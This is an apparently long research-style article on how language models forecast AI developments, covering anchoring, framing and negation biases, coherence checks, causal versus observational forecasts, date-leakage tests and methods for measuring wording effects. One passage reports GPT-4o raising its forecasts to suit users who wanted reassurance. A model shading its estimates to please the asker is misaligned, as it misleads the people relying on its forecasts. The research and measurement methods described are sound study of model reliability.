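The most common explanation is that models learn these habits from human writing. Huang and colleagues describe cognitive biases as inherited from training text. People write "probably around 2,000" after reading 2,500, so a system that learns to predict their words should do the same. This is plausible, but the models often don't behave like people. People rely partly on an anchor even when they know something about the answer, but gpt-oss-120B did not show this pattern, and Jev reversed the human framing effect in the new scenario.

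There is better evidence that models recognise famous experiments. In one well-known problem, people wrongly judge that someone is more likely to have a particular job *and* belong to an activist group than to have the job. Jev answered the original version correctly in all 500 trials and an adapted version wrongly in all 500. In a further test with 30 such problems, it made the same error in 54% of responses. The training text probably contains the original problem with its solution. So a model's success on a classic test is weak evidence that it will avoid the error on a new question about AI.

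A second explanation is that models tend to agree with the asker. Schoenegger and colleagues found some support for this in real forecasts, where the average model forecast was significantly above 50% even though the questions resolved yes and no about equally often. The models may have had a habit of answering yes, or they may have overestimated how often newsworthy things happen. Asking the same questions in negated form would help distinguish the two, because a habit of agreeing would raise the forecasts for both versions, so that they added up to more than 100%.

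The other experiments suggest that not all models lean towards yes. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, the Llama models leaned towards yes by up to 2.4 percentage points, while OpenAI's models leaned towards no by about one point. Hasan and colleagues also found strong leanings in both directions, and they cite earlier work in which models tended to answer no in English. Saying yes is also different from pleasing the asker. Someone who asks "Surely there's no real danger?" wants agreement but hopes for a low probability. When GPT-4o raised its forecast for users who wanted to reassure somebody, it was responding to a wish, not choosing between yes and no.

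Researchers have also looked for the cause inside small models. Their main technique is to run a model on two prompts that differ only in the anchor, copy some of its internal values from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, those values help carry the anchor's influence. Huang and colleagues tried this with ten questions on Llama-3.1-8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in roughly the first half.

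Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, made a more detailed search in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 100 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence about a slot machine, and compared the number in that sentence with a string of Xs. They ranked the connections between each model's components by how much they contributed to the anchor's effect. High and low anchors worked through largely the same connections, so these models don't seem to have separate mechanisms for raising and lowering estimates.

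The signal's location varied, however. The Llama models carried it mostly in their earlier layers, which partly agrees with Huang and colleagues, but the Qwen models did so in the middle and later layers. Training the models to follow instructions also changed which connections mattered most. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that, in six open models, a larger shift in the answers did not necessarily mean that the anchor's part of the prompt contributed more to them. So there is good evidence that researchers can trace an anchor's influence in small models, but not that a single mechanism explains it.

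The negation errors have a more specific explanation. In the open models that Yoon and colleagues examined, a "not" weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as Paris instead of Madrid. If the model's confidence in Madrid is very high, it may still answer Madrid. This explains the link between confidence and repetition when a model chooses a word, but a model that has to subtract 10% from 100% may use a quite different mechanism.

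Tracing how an irrelevant number affects a model's answer also doesn't show that blocking the effect would improve the model's forecasts. The connections that transmit a slot machine's 114 may also transmit a market price or a base rate. If they do, weakening them would reduce the influence of useful numbers as well as irrelevant ones.

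## Do models reason correctly from assumptions about the future of AI?

An irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine, should not change a forecast, but an assumption about the future often should. For instance, assuming a ban on large training runs should push back the forecast date of AGI. It is hard to tell whether a model has changed its forecast by the right amount, because most of the futures people ask about never happen. But anyone can immediately check whether a model's conditional and unconditional forecasts are consistent with each other.

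### The total probability check

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that governments will pause the development of the most advanced AI before 2030. It also gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to run a software company alone by 2030 if there is a pause, and a 60% chance if there isn't. By the law of total probability, its unconditional forecast has to be the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of each case:

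0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%

If the model answers 60% to the plain question, it has given its forecast for a world without a pause. That would be consistent with its conditional forecasts only if the chance of a pause were zero, so the model probably didn't account for pauses until a prompt mentioned them. Its other answers imply 48%, so the error is 0.49 in log-odds. An answer of 54% would imply a 15% chance of a pause, half the 30% the model gave when asked directly. An answer above 60% or below 20% would contradict the conditional forecasts whatever the chance of a pause, because the overall forecast should be a weighted average of the two.

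The check doesn't show which number is wrong. The model may have given pauses their proper weight in the plain question, and 30% may be too high because asking directly about a pause made it seem more likely. Forecasts can also pass the check and still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent.

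### Do the numbers fit together?

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this check on seven current models. In a typical item, three newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. In separate conversations, the model estimates the chance that the plant will close, the chance that one of the newspapers is careful, the chance of closure if that newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careless. The table shows the average gap, in log-odds, between the model's direct estimate of closure and the estimate implied by its other answers. The hardest items express the evidence in words such as "usually" and require several claims to all be true.

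| Model | All items | Hardest items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

The 0.49 gap in the pause example would be unusual for GPT-6.1 Sol or Opus 5.5, but ordinary for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the hardest items. Those items also most resemble forecasts about AI, which usually rest on verbal evidence and several uncertain steps.

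Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random scatter from contradictions that persist across wordings. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from scatter, which averaging several answers would reduce. Gemini's answers varied about as much with the wording, but its contradictions persisted, so averaging would remove only part of its gap. The persistent contradictions mostly differed from item to item, so a fixed correction would not remove them either.

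When a model's direct and combined answers differed by more than 0.5, its direct answer was between 2.2 and 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they nearly agreed, so a large gap is a useful warning of error. Some of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the two answers disagreed strongly, Gemini's combined answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, but Haiku's was closer only 28% of the time. So breaking a question about AI into a pause branch and a no-pause branch doesn't necessarily improve the forecast.

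These puzzles were about invented plants and machines. Forecasts of real events can be much less consistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took questions from ForecastBench, generated related questions for each one, including its negation, and had GPT-5.1 research and answer each question separately. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but GPT-5.1's forecasts were typically off by about 22 percentage points. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.1 is older than the models in the table and could find different news on each search.

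Such forecasts are easier to make coherent than to make more accurate. Yuan and colleagues improved the Brier score by 2.8% by moving each set of forecasts to the nearest coherent numbers. A language model with no special training also produced perfectly coherent forecasts, but its Brier score was 4% worse than that of the original forecasts. The best method, which improved the score by 9.3%, was to train a small model to revise all the forecasts in a set using the reasoning behind each one. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. Contradictory forecasts often rest on different evidence, and a method that uses only the numbers can't account for which evidence is better.

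Models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of various next-day movements in share prices, and measured how far the probabilities would have to move to become coherent. The average was 0.2 percentage points for the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the worst, Mistral Small 3.2. Yet all 15 models had Brier scores, a measure of accuracy, between 0.197 and 0.216. Coherence got worse when the questions linked several days or two companies, much as a question about a chain of AI developments would link several events. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make coherence ten times worse.

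*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models correctly interpret prediction markets whose outcomes exclude or contain one another. This is compatible with the studies that find problems, because a model can identify two outcomes as mutually exclusive and still give them probabilities that add up to 120% when asked about each in a separate conversation.

### Seeing a law and passing a law

Coherence tests can't show whether a conditional forecast is right. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did worse on conditional questions, and Alexander says their errors looked like a misunderstanding of the concept itself. The institute doesn't seem to have published this test, so the size of the difference is unknown. Experts there told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that models are probably still worse at this than top superforecasters. They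 wouldn't guess how models compare with an average smart person. They are working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months. The companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to their customers.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can badly mislead someone who wants to choose a policy. Imagine an emergency law that requires a licence to train the most powerful AI systems. Legislators are much more likely to pass it if AI systems have already done something alarming. Suppose the law reduces the risk of a serious accident in every case:

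| What has happened | Share of futures | Chance the law passes | Accident risk without the law | Accident risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incidents | 30% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| No alarming incidents | 70% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

If we *see* the law pass, there have probably been alarming incidents, since they occurred in 77% of the futures with the law but only 9% of those without it. The risk of an accident is therefore 24% if we see the law pass and 13% if we don't. If we *bring about* the law in all futures, alarming incidents still occur in 30% of them, and the risk is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5%. If we prevent the law in all futures, the risk is 19%. The law therefore cuts the risk by a third, but someone who took the difference between 24% and 13% as its effect would conclude that it nearly doubles the risk.

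Models usually make this distinction correctly when they have all the numbers. Potash gave the seven models tables of batteries in which the production line affected both the charging speed and the battery's lifespan. The models had to say what would happen if every battery were charged at a given speed. Only two of the 70 answers were clearly inconsistent with the model's own adjustment for the production line. In one, DeepSeek gave 67%, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, instead of the correct 60.5%. It had therefore answered the "see" question, although elsewhere it had correctly stated every number needed for the right answer.

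Nobody has such a table for AI policy. Alexander reports that the institute's experts suggest having an AI forecaster estimate the outcome for every combination of the relevant background conditions, then comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for a machine. At least one company does something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works. The forecaster would still have to choose the right conditions. Including alarming incidents that precede the law corrects the error above. But including how many companies stop training after the law passes would hide part of the law's effect, because it reduces risk partly by getting companies to stop.

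### Replaying history in Freeciv

Since real history happens only once, the institute tests causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) let computer players run a game to turn 60, then give a language model a written report on the state of the world. The model forecasts events between 30 and 210 turns later, such as whether a civilisation's treasury will exceed a certain amount. To test a causal forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and continue the game.

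The researchers have so far tried two changes, turning a civilisation's government into a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models they examined gave forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game when told about the change than when not told. The improvements were small, averaging between 0.013 and 0.062, apparently in Brier points.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the word "if" alone affected the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions, 0.165 on questions with an empty condition, and 0.360 on questions about the switch to a republic. They conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition, which seems right, but this doesn't show that it responded well. If the 0.360 score comes from the altered games, the model would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. If it comes from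 the original games, it mainly shows that the forecasts changed.

These trials can't yet show whether models confuse what follows when an event is observed with what follows when someone causes it. Testing that would also require questions about games where a civilisation becomes a republic on its own. Lee and colleagues, who describe their causal tests as demonstrations, had not released any such questions by June 2026. How far success in the game carries over to real events is also unclear. On forecasts 30 turns ahead, the ranking of 30 models agreed fairly well with their ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions (a correlation of 0.63), but the correlation fell to 0.43 when all horizons were combined. The game also has fixed rules and computer players that follow simple programs, whereas companies and governments would look for ways around an AI treaty.

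Replaying a game has one great advantage over real forecasting: researchers can run the same position many times to estimate how likely an outcome is. If 200 of 1,000 replays lead to war, the probability of war from that position is about 20%, and a single forecast can be compared directly with that figure. Lee and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts this way in future.

### The AI forecast inside a forecast about colds

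Many of the assumptions about AI that affect a forecast are not stated in the question. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, FutureSearch gave a probability of 7% and listed several obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine research have failed, and few people would use a nasal spray every day to avoid a mild illness. It concluded that halving colds in 14 years would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration".

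That phrase makes the 7% ambiguous. If it is the probability without transformative AI, the unconditional forecast should be higher. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI greatly speeds up medical research in time, and a 30% chance that colds would then halve. The overall probability is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 7% = 16%. But the 7% may already include this possibility. If the system's forecasts were 2% without such AI and 30% with it, an overall forecast of 7% would imply about an 18% chance of transformative AI.

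A reader who disagrees with the system about AI needs to know which of these it meant. Preseen's 8.8% and the human superforecaster's 5% to 10% don't help, because they may contain the same assumption. (AI also wouldn't remove every obstacle. A perfect nasal spray is no use to people who won't take it.)

The same problem affects any forecast that reaches far enough ahead. The number of radiologists, the cost of solar power and the size of the Chinese economy in 2045 all depend on what AI can do by then. A forecaster who relies on historical rates is implicitly forecasting that AI will change these things no faster than past technologies did, and forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress.

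Models can also assume too much continuity in the opposite sense, by expecting rapid growth to continue. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about 30 models the rising part of 50 simulated epidemics as unlabeled numbers and asked for a range of possible values up to 210 steps later. In every epidemic, a public health measure eventually brought cases down. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the numbers rose linearly before the same kind of crash, more capable models did better (+0.61). In the epidemics, the more capable models were better at spotting exponential growth, so the upper ends of their ranges overshot further when it ended.

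The pattern also appeared in real data on Covid, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. Telling the models that the trend "may or may not continue" did not improve their forecasts for Covid or hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

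Merrill and colleagues did not test data on AI, but AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks that AI can do have grown much like the data they did test. A shortage of chips or an international pause could break that growth. A capable model given a list of past values might therefore overshoot, even though models asked questions in words tended to date scientific advances too late. The evidence for overshooting is limited, however, because Merrill and colleagues chose cases in which growth did break, except for measles and the games. Where growth continues, the model with the steepest extrapolation will look best.

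### Which year does the model think it is?

Every forecast also depends on an assumption about the present. A model whose training data ends in 2024 may treat that year's AI as the latest unless the prompt or a web search corrects it. This can cause two errors that partly cancel. The first is counting too many years before the deadline. Suppose a model gives some capability a 10% chance of arriving each year, and is asked at the end of 2026 how likely it is to arrive before 2030. With three years left, the answer should be 27%, but a model that assumes it is still the end of 2024 would count five years and answer 41%. The second error is underestimating how far AI has come, which lowers the yearly chance. The final number could look sensible even though both assumptions are wrong.

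*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a central bank working paper, offers a way to detect such effects. Economists often test a language model on past data by telling it to ignore everything it knows about events after a certain date, and the paper examines whether models can do this. One prompt gives today's date as 15 May 2005, lists the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. It forbids the use of any other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt keeps the same figures and 2002 limit but sets today's date well after the model's release. The model has no knowledge of what happened after that later date, so if its forecasts differ between the two prompts, it has probably used forbidden knowledge in the first.

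Another test moves the knowledge limit up to the date of the original forecast. If a model passes the first test but its forecasts still differ in this one, the likely cause is that it knows far more about the background to a past date than it will know about any future one. Tests on past data would then overstate how well it will forecast in use. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed both tests.

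This wouldn't necessarily have been apparent from their written reasoning. In one answer to the 2005 prompt, the model argued from the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s that steady increases would raise the rate by about two percentage points, from 3% to 5%. The rate was 5% in May 2006. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the model worked out the number or remembered it.

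This makes it hard to test AI forecasting on the past by telling a model to pretend it is 2022, because the model may know about ChatGPT. A fake date test for AI would also need a different interpretation. Suppose a prompt states the best current score on a benchmark and changes only today's date, from 2026 to 2036. A good forecaster should answer differently, because the same score ten years later means progress has been slow. This applies less strongly to economic forecasts, though a model might reasonably expect the economy of a distant year to behave differently from that of 2005.

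### Four theories of history

An assumption can also be a whole theory of how the world works. *Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?* describes an experiment that gave two language models four theories of history and asked how likely 20 invented nations were to collapse. Across 600 forecasts, the theory changed the probabilities but hardly changed how the nations ranked, with a correlation of 0.98. One theory pushed forecasts towards collapse, flipping seven in that direction and none in the other.

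A theory can do this by adding about the same amount to every forecast's log-odds. For example, adding 1 turns 10% into 23%, 30% into 54% and 60% into 80%. The riskiest nation stays the riskiest, so any of the theories could be used to decide which nations to worry about, but they would give very different estimates of how many will collapse. Because the nations are invented, there are no real outcomes to check which theory gives the right level of risk.

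The result might not carry over to AI. Theories about AI disagree about both the overall level of danger and which dangers are greatest. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, like electricity, may worry most about misuse by people, while someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly may worry most about loss of control. A model that reasoned properly from each view should rank the risks differently under each. If its ranking stayed the same, that would suggest it had picked up each theory's general optimism or pessimism without following its reasoning.

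The political scientist Philip Tetlock has proposed using this dependence to test rival schools of thought. According to Marginal Revolution's *Tetlock on Testing Grand Theories with AI* (2024), models would reconstruct each school as it stood around 1990 and make the conditional forecasts that follow from it. Researchers could then compare those forecasts with events. But if changing the school only moves every forecast up or down, the comparison will mainly measure how pessimistic each school is, rather than how well it understands causes. The models would also have to make their forecasts without using knowledge of events after 1990, which the fake date tests suggest they can't reliably do.

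### "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown"

Published AI timelines often include conditions that people leave out when they repeat them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. It forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means roughly AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The post's own title, that it looks like "the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the condition about a slowdown.

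Dropping the condition can change the forecast considerably. Suppose "probably" means a 70% chance of arrival in 2027 without a substantial slowdown, the chance of such a slowdown is 25%, and the chance of arrival in 2027 would then be 10%. The unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%. Reporting 70% as the unconditional probability is the same mistake the model made when it answered 60% instead of 48%.

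It also removes the part of the forecast that matters most to a government, which is that policy could change the date. Lifland and colleagues evidently think it could, since they call for an industry-wide pause in the same post, but an official who hears only "2027" may conclude that it can't. The group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* has superintelligence arriving in 2040 after decisive action by the US and China, and in 2030 without it. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, but it shows how large a difference the group considers plausible. If governments did impose a pause and no such researcher appeared in 2027, that wouldn't make the original forecast wrong.

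The 2027 forecast also depends on evidence that may be mistaken. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They kept only the runs of their forecasting model that matched this figure, and got a median arrival date of February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%, so the February date comes from a small and unusual set of runs. When something so improbable happens, the model itself may be wrong, and they discuss several ways it might be. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't rely on those few runs, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

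Other qualifiers are just as easy to omit. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can have only a 15% chance if the rest of the probability is spread over the following decades. Similarly, the expert median of 2050 for AI that beats top professionals is conditional on such AI arriving this century.

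A question's wording can also contain unstated assumptions. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people and four models sentences such as "If Daniel drinks tea, he will make tea for his sister", and asked how likely it was that Daniel had a sister. People took account of whether the "if" clause made the unstated assumption more likely. The models' answers matched people's to varying degrees, and the models that matched best often gave incoherent reasons. The study used everyday sentences, but questions about AI can contain the same kind of assumption. For example, "If China joins the talks, will the AI treaty's inspectors have access to data centres?" assumes that there will be a treaty with inspectors, and doesn't make clear whether that depends on China joining.

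A language model that searches the web will find many AI timelines quoted without the assumptions behind them. If it reads that superhuman AI researchers are coming in 2027 and repeats this as its own forecast, that forecast also assumes that nobody will slow AI down. A user can check whether the model's other answers are consistent with this assumption by asking it, in a separate conversation, how likely a slowdown is.

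## How can the effect of the wording be measured?

A team that relies on a model's AI forecasts can measure how much the wording affects them by phrasing each question in several ways, asking each version many times, and comparing the answers. Results for other models are a poor guide. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested choices between a safe option and a gamble. Two of the models kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between gain and loss wordings, while other gaps were under 10 points. The paper recommends testing the specific model and prompt that will be used.

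### Measuring the noise first

A team should repeat the identical prompt before it tests any rewording. Until it knows how much the forecast varies when the prompt stays the same, it can't tell whether a move from 10% to 15% came from the wording.

Before testing how news articles change forecasts, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran this control by putting the same 500 ForecastBench questions to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, twice. The two forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average, and about 12% of forecasts moved from one side of 50% to the other. Each forecast was the median of five attempts, so single attempts would probably have differed more.

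The noise floor, or how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, differs greatly between models. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models six times each for the probability that each of 150 cancer trials would run to completion. For a typical trial, the answers had a standard deviation of about two percentage points. But on 21% of the trials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash jumped between 0% and 100%. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about share prices, 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

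Setting the temperature, which controls random word choice, to zero doesn't remove the need to repeat each prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that answers can still vary at that setting. It also warns that some providers store answers and return them when the same prompt arrives again, which would make the answers appear not to vary. A team can switch off this storage or add a unique code to each prompt.

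Adding text to a prompt can also move a forecast, whatever the text says. Lu and Zhang therefore used five balanced articles on each question's topic as a placebo. These raised Qwen's forecasts by 0.036 on average. Random differences in both directions should almost cancel out over 500 questions, so this was a real shift. Lu and Zhang subtracted it from the effects of their other articles. In a test of wording, the placebo can be an irrelevant sentence. Andrews and Sarkar found that even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent.

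### Writing versions that ask the same thing

Each question needs one set of resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the event has happened, and every version of the question should include them word for word. People who didn't write the versions should then look for any possible future in which two versions would resolve inconsistently.

Rewording a question can easily change its meaning. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes an example question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. The deadline in its title is "before 2030", but its criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. A rewording based only on the title would shorten the period by a year.

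Models can do the first round of checking. Yuan and colleagues had a model judge the related questions they had generated, and it rejected one of 1,581 negations and 35 of 404 sets of mutually exclusive alternatives. People then reviewed 50 approved sets of each kind and found no errors, though a sample of 50 without errors is still compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. A team with ten AI questions can read every version itself.

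The answer format must also stay the same. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried five prompts on multiple-choice questions. One left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were cut off. With that prompt excluded, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised this to 70%.

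### Crossing the factors

The treaty question could vary in three ways:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Negation | "sign a treaty" or "sign no treaty" |
| Anchor | No number, or "Is the probability higher or lower than 10%?", or the same with 90% |
| Presupposition | "As the United States and China both develop AI, …" or "As the United States and China move towards an agreement on AI, …" |

The neutral opening is a placebo for the loaded one, because it adds about as much text without taking an agreement for granted. The prompt can also state that a random-number generator produced the anchor, so the model has no reason to treat it as a hint.

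Combining every version of each factor with every version of the others gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 prompts. If the team runs each prompt 20 times, it gets 240 answers per question, and every answer helps to measure the effects of all three factors. The team can compare the 120 answers to plain prompts with the 120 answers to negated ones, then regroup the same 240 answers to compare the two openings, with 120 answers for each.

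The team has to convert the negated answers into probabilities of a treaty before comparing them with the plain ones, but it should measure the effect of the anchors before converting. If a 90% anchor raises a model's answer to the negated question, the converted probability of a treaty falls, so the anchor would seem to shift the forecast in the wrong direction.

Each call to the model should start a fresh session. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 share-price events in one prompt, its contradictions almost disappeared. A test that combined its questions in one prompt would miss contradictions that users see when they ask one question at a time.

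The team should also run all 240 calls in random order. Fezzi collected answers twice, about a week apart, and found that a newer Gemini model was answering under the old name in the second round. The score for telling completed trials from stopped ones rose from 0.815 to 0.868, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a team ran all the plain questions in one week and all the negated ones in the next, it could mistake such an upgrade for an effect of negation.

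Systems that search the web add another source of noise, because each run may find different articles. It makes sense to test the model on a fixed set of articles first, and then test the whole system. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cost $8, and at that price 240 runs would cost $1,920 per question.

### How many runs?

Let σ be the standard deviation of single answers to an identical prompt, in log-odds, and n the number of runs per wording. The smallest shift that the test can reliably detect is about

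2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. If σ is 0.5 and n is 20, the result is 2.8 × 0.5 × √0.1 = 0.44, roughly the difference between 10% and 15%. Smaller shifts need far more runs:

| Shift in log-odds | Moves 10% to about | Runs per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 20% | 6 |
| 0.44 | 15% | 20 |
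| 0.20 | 12% | 98 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 392 |

The 0.5 is an assumption, and the team should replace it with the figure from its own repeats. Dividing a small standard deviation in probability by p(1 − p) converts it to log-odds. The standard deviation of two percentage points that Fezzi found would be 0.08 in log-odds for a forecast near 50%, 0.22 near 10%, and about 1 near 2%. Doubling σ quadruples the number of runs needed, so testing small risks can take many runs.

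These numbers are larger than a forecaster needs for accuracy. Alur and colleagues drew 50 forecasts per question and found that averaging more than a handful added little. A test of wording needs more forecasts because it has to detect a difference between two noisy averages.

The formula is not much use for a model whose answers jump between 0% and 100%. Log-odds are infinite at those values, so a team would have to cap the answers, for example at 0.5% and 99.5%. If half of the answers were at each cap, σ would be 5.3, and detecting a shift of 0.44 would take more than 2,000 runs per wording. Reporting how often each wording produced each extreme would be more useful.

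Failing to detect a shift doesn't show that there isn't one. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* therefore set a threshold of 10 percentage points and allowed an "inconclusive" verdict. Of 18 combinations of a model and an amount of extra information, ten still showed an effect of wording, two were within the threshold and six were inconclusive. A team could set its threshold at 0.2 in log-odds and require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within 0.2 of zero. With 20 runs per wording and σ at 0.5, the interval extends 0.31 either side of the estimate, so it could never meet that requirement. With the 120 runs on each side of the negation comparison, it extends only 0.13.

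The team can also estimate the average effect more precisely by spreading its runs over many questions. Suppose the effect of a loaded presupposition varies from one AI question to another with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the team spends 400 calls on one question, its estimate of the average effect has a standard error of 0.40, nearly all of it from the variation between questions. If it spends the same 400 calls on 20 questions, with ten runs per wording, the standard error falls to 0.10. Testing one question is enough if the team cares only about that question.

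Finally, the team should choose its comparisons in advance. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs, and about three of those would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance even if wording had no effect.

### Splitting up the variation

With several questions, wordings and models, the team can estimate how much each contributes to the variation in the forecasts. Suppose answers to identical prompts have a variance of 0.25 (the square of 0.5). For each question and model, the team averages the 20 runs of each wording, and finds that the 12 averages have a variance of 0.10. Some of that is leftover noise, because an average of 20 runs still has a noise variance of 0.25/20 = 0.0125. The wording's own contribution is therefore 0.0875. The same kind of subtraction gives the contributions of questions and models:

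| Source | Variance | Share of total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.50 | 70% | 1.22 |
| Model | 0.30 | 14% | 0.55 |
| Wording | 0.09 | 4% | 0.30 |
| Noise | 0.25 | 12% | 0.50 |

These figures are invented for illustration. With one run per wording, the 12 answers would have a variance of 0.34, and a team that attributed all of it to wording would overstate the effect almost fourfold. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against the same mistake, having found that noise made up 10% to 34% of the variance in creative tasks.

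Shares of variance can also understate the effect of wording. Wording accounts for only 4% of the variance here because the questions differ so much, but a shift of one standard deviation (0.30) is enough to turn a forecast of 10% into 13%. Similarly, *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) repeated 6,075 forecasts three times and found that about 96% of the variance lay between the survey responses being forecast. The repeats therefore differed little compared with the differences between responses, but the noise could still be large compared with an effect of wording.

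Part of a wording's effect may be the same for every question, and part may differ from question to question. Messing's statistical model estimates the two parts separately. The simpler model in *Brittlebench* (2026) treats each wording as belonging to a single question, so it combines the two parts. Separating them is useful because a team could correct for a presupposition that always adds 0.3, but not for one that adds 0.8 on one question and subtracts 0.2 on the next.

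Collecting more answers to a single wording doesn't solve the problem. In one of Messing's tests, a model judged which of two chatbot responses was better. With one judge and one prompt, intervals meant to contain the true average 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 comparisons. The extra comparisons gave a more precise estimate of what that judge would say under that prompt, not of the true average.

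### Contradictions that a trader could exploit

Paleka and colleagues extend the idea of comparing equivalent wordings to ten rules that connect forecasts. Six of them are:

| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A treaty and no treaty |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | "Sign a treaty" and "conclude a treaty", with the same criteria |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | A treaty before 2030 and before 2035 |
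| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | A serious accident and a treaty |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | An accident, a treaty if there is an accident, and both |
| Exclusive parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | An accident, a treaty without an accident, and either |

The others are two rules about "or", a conditional rule for three events, and the total probability check.

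Different rules need a common unit, and Paleka and colleagues use the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictions. Suppose a model gives a treaty 20% and "no treaty" 70%, which implies 30% for a treaty. The model's forecasts serve as prices in two markets. A trader who moves a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The trader's best move is to make both markets imply 24.7%, the average of the two forecasts in log-odds:

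- If the countries sign a treaty, the trader earns ln(0.247/0.2) + ln(0.247/0.3) = 0.013.
- If they don't, the trader earns ln(0.753/0.8) + ln(0.753/0.7) = 0.013.

In a market with a one-dollar subsidy, that is a guaranteed profit of 1.3 cents, whereas a coherent forecaster would leave none. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly the score for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

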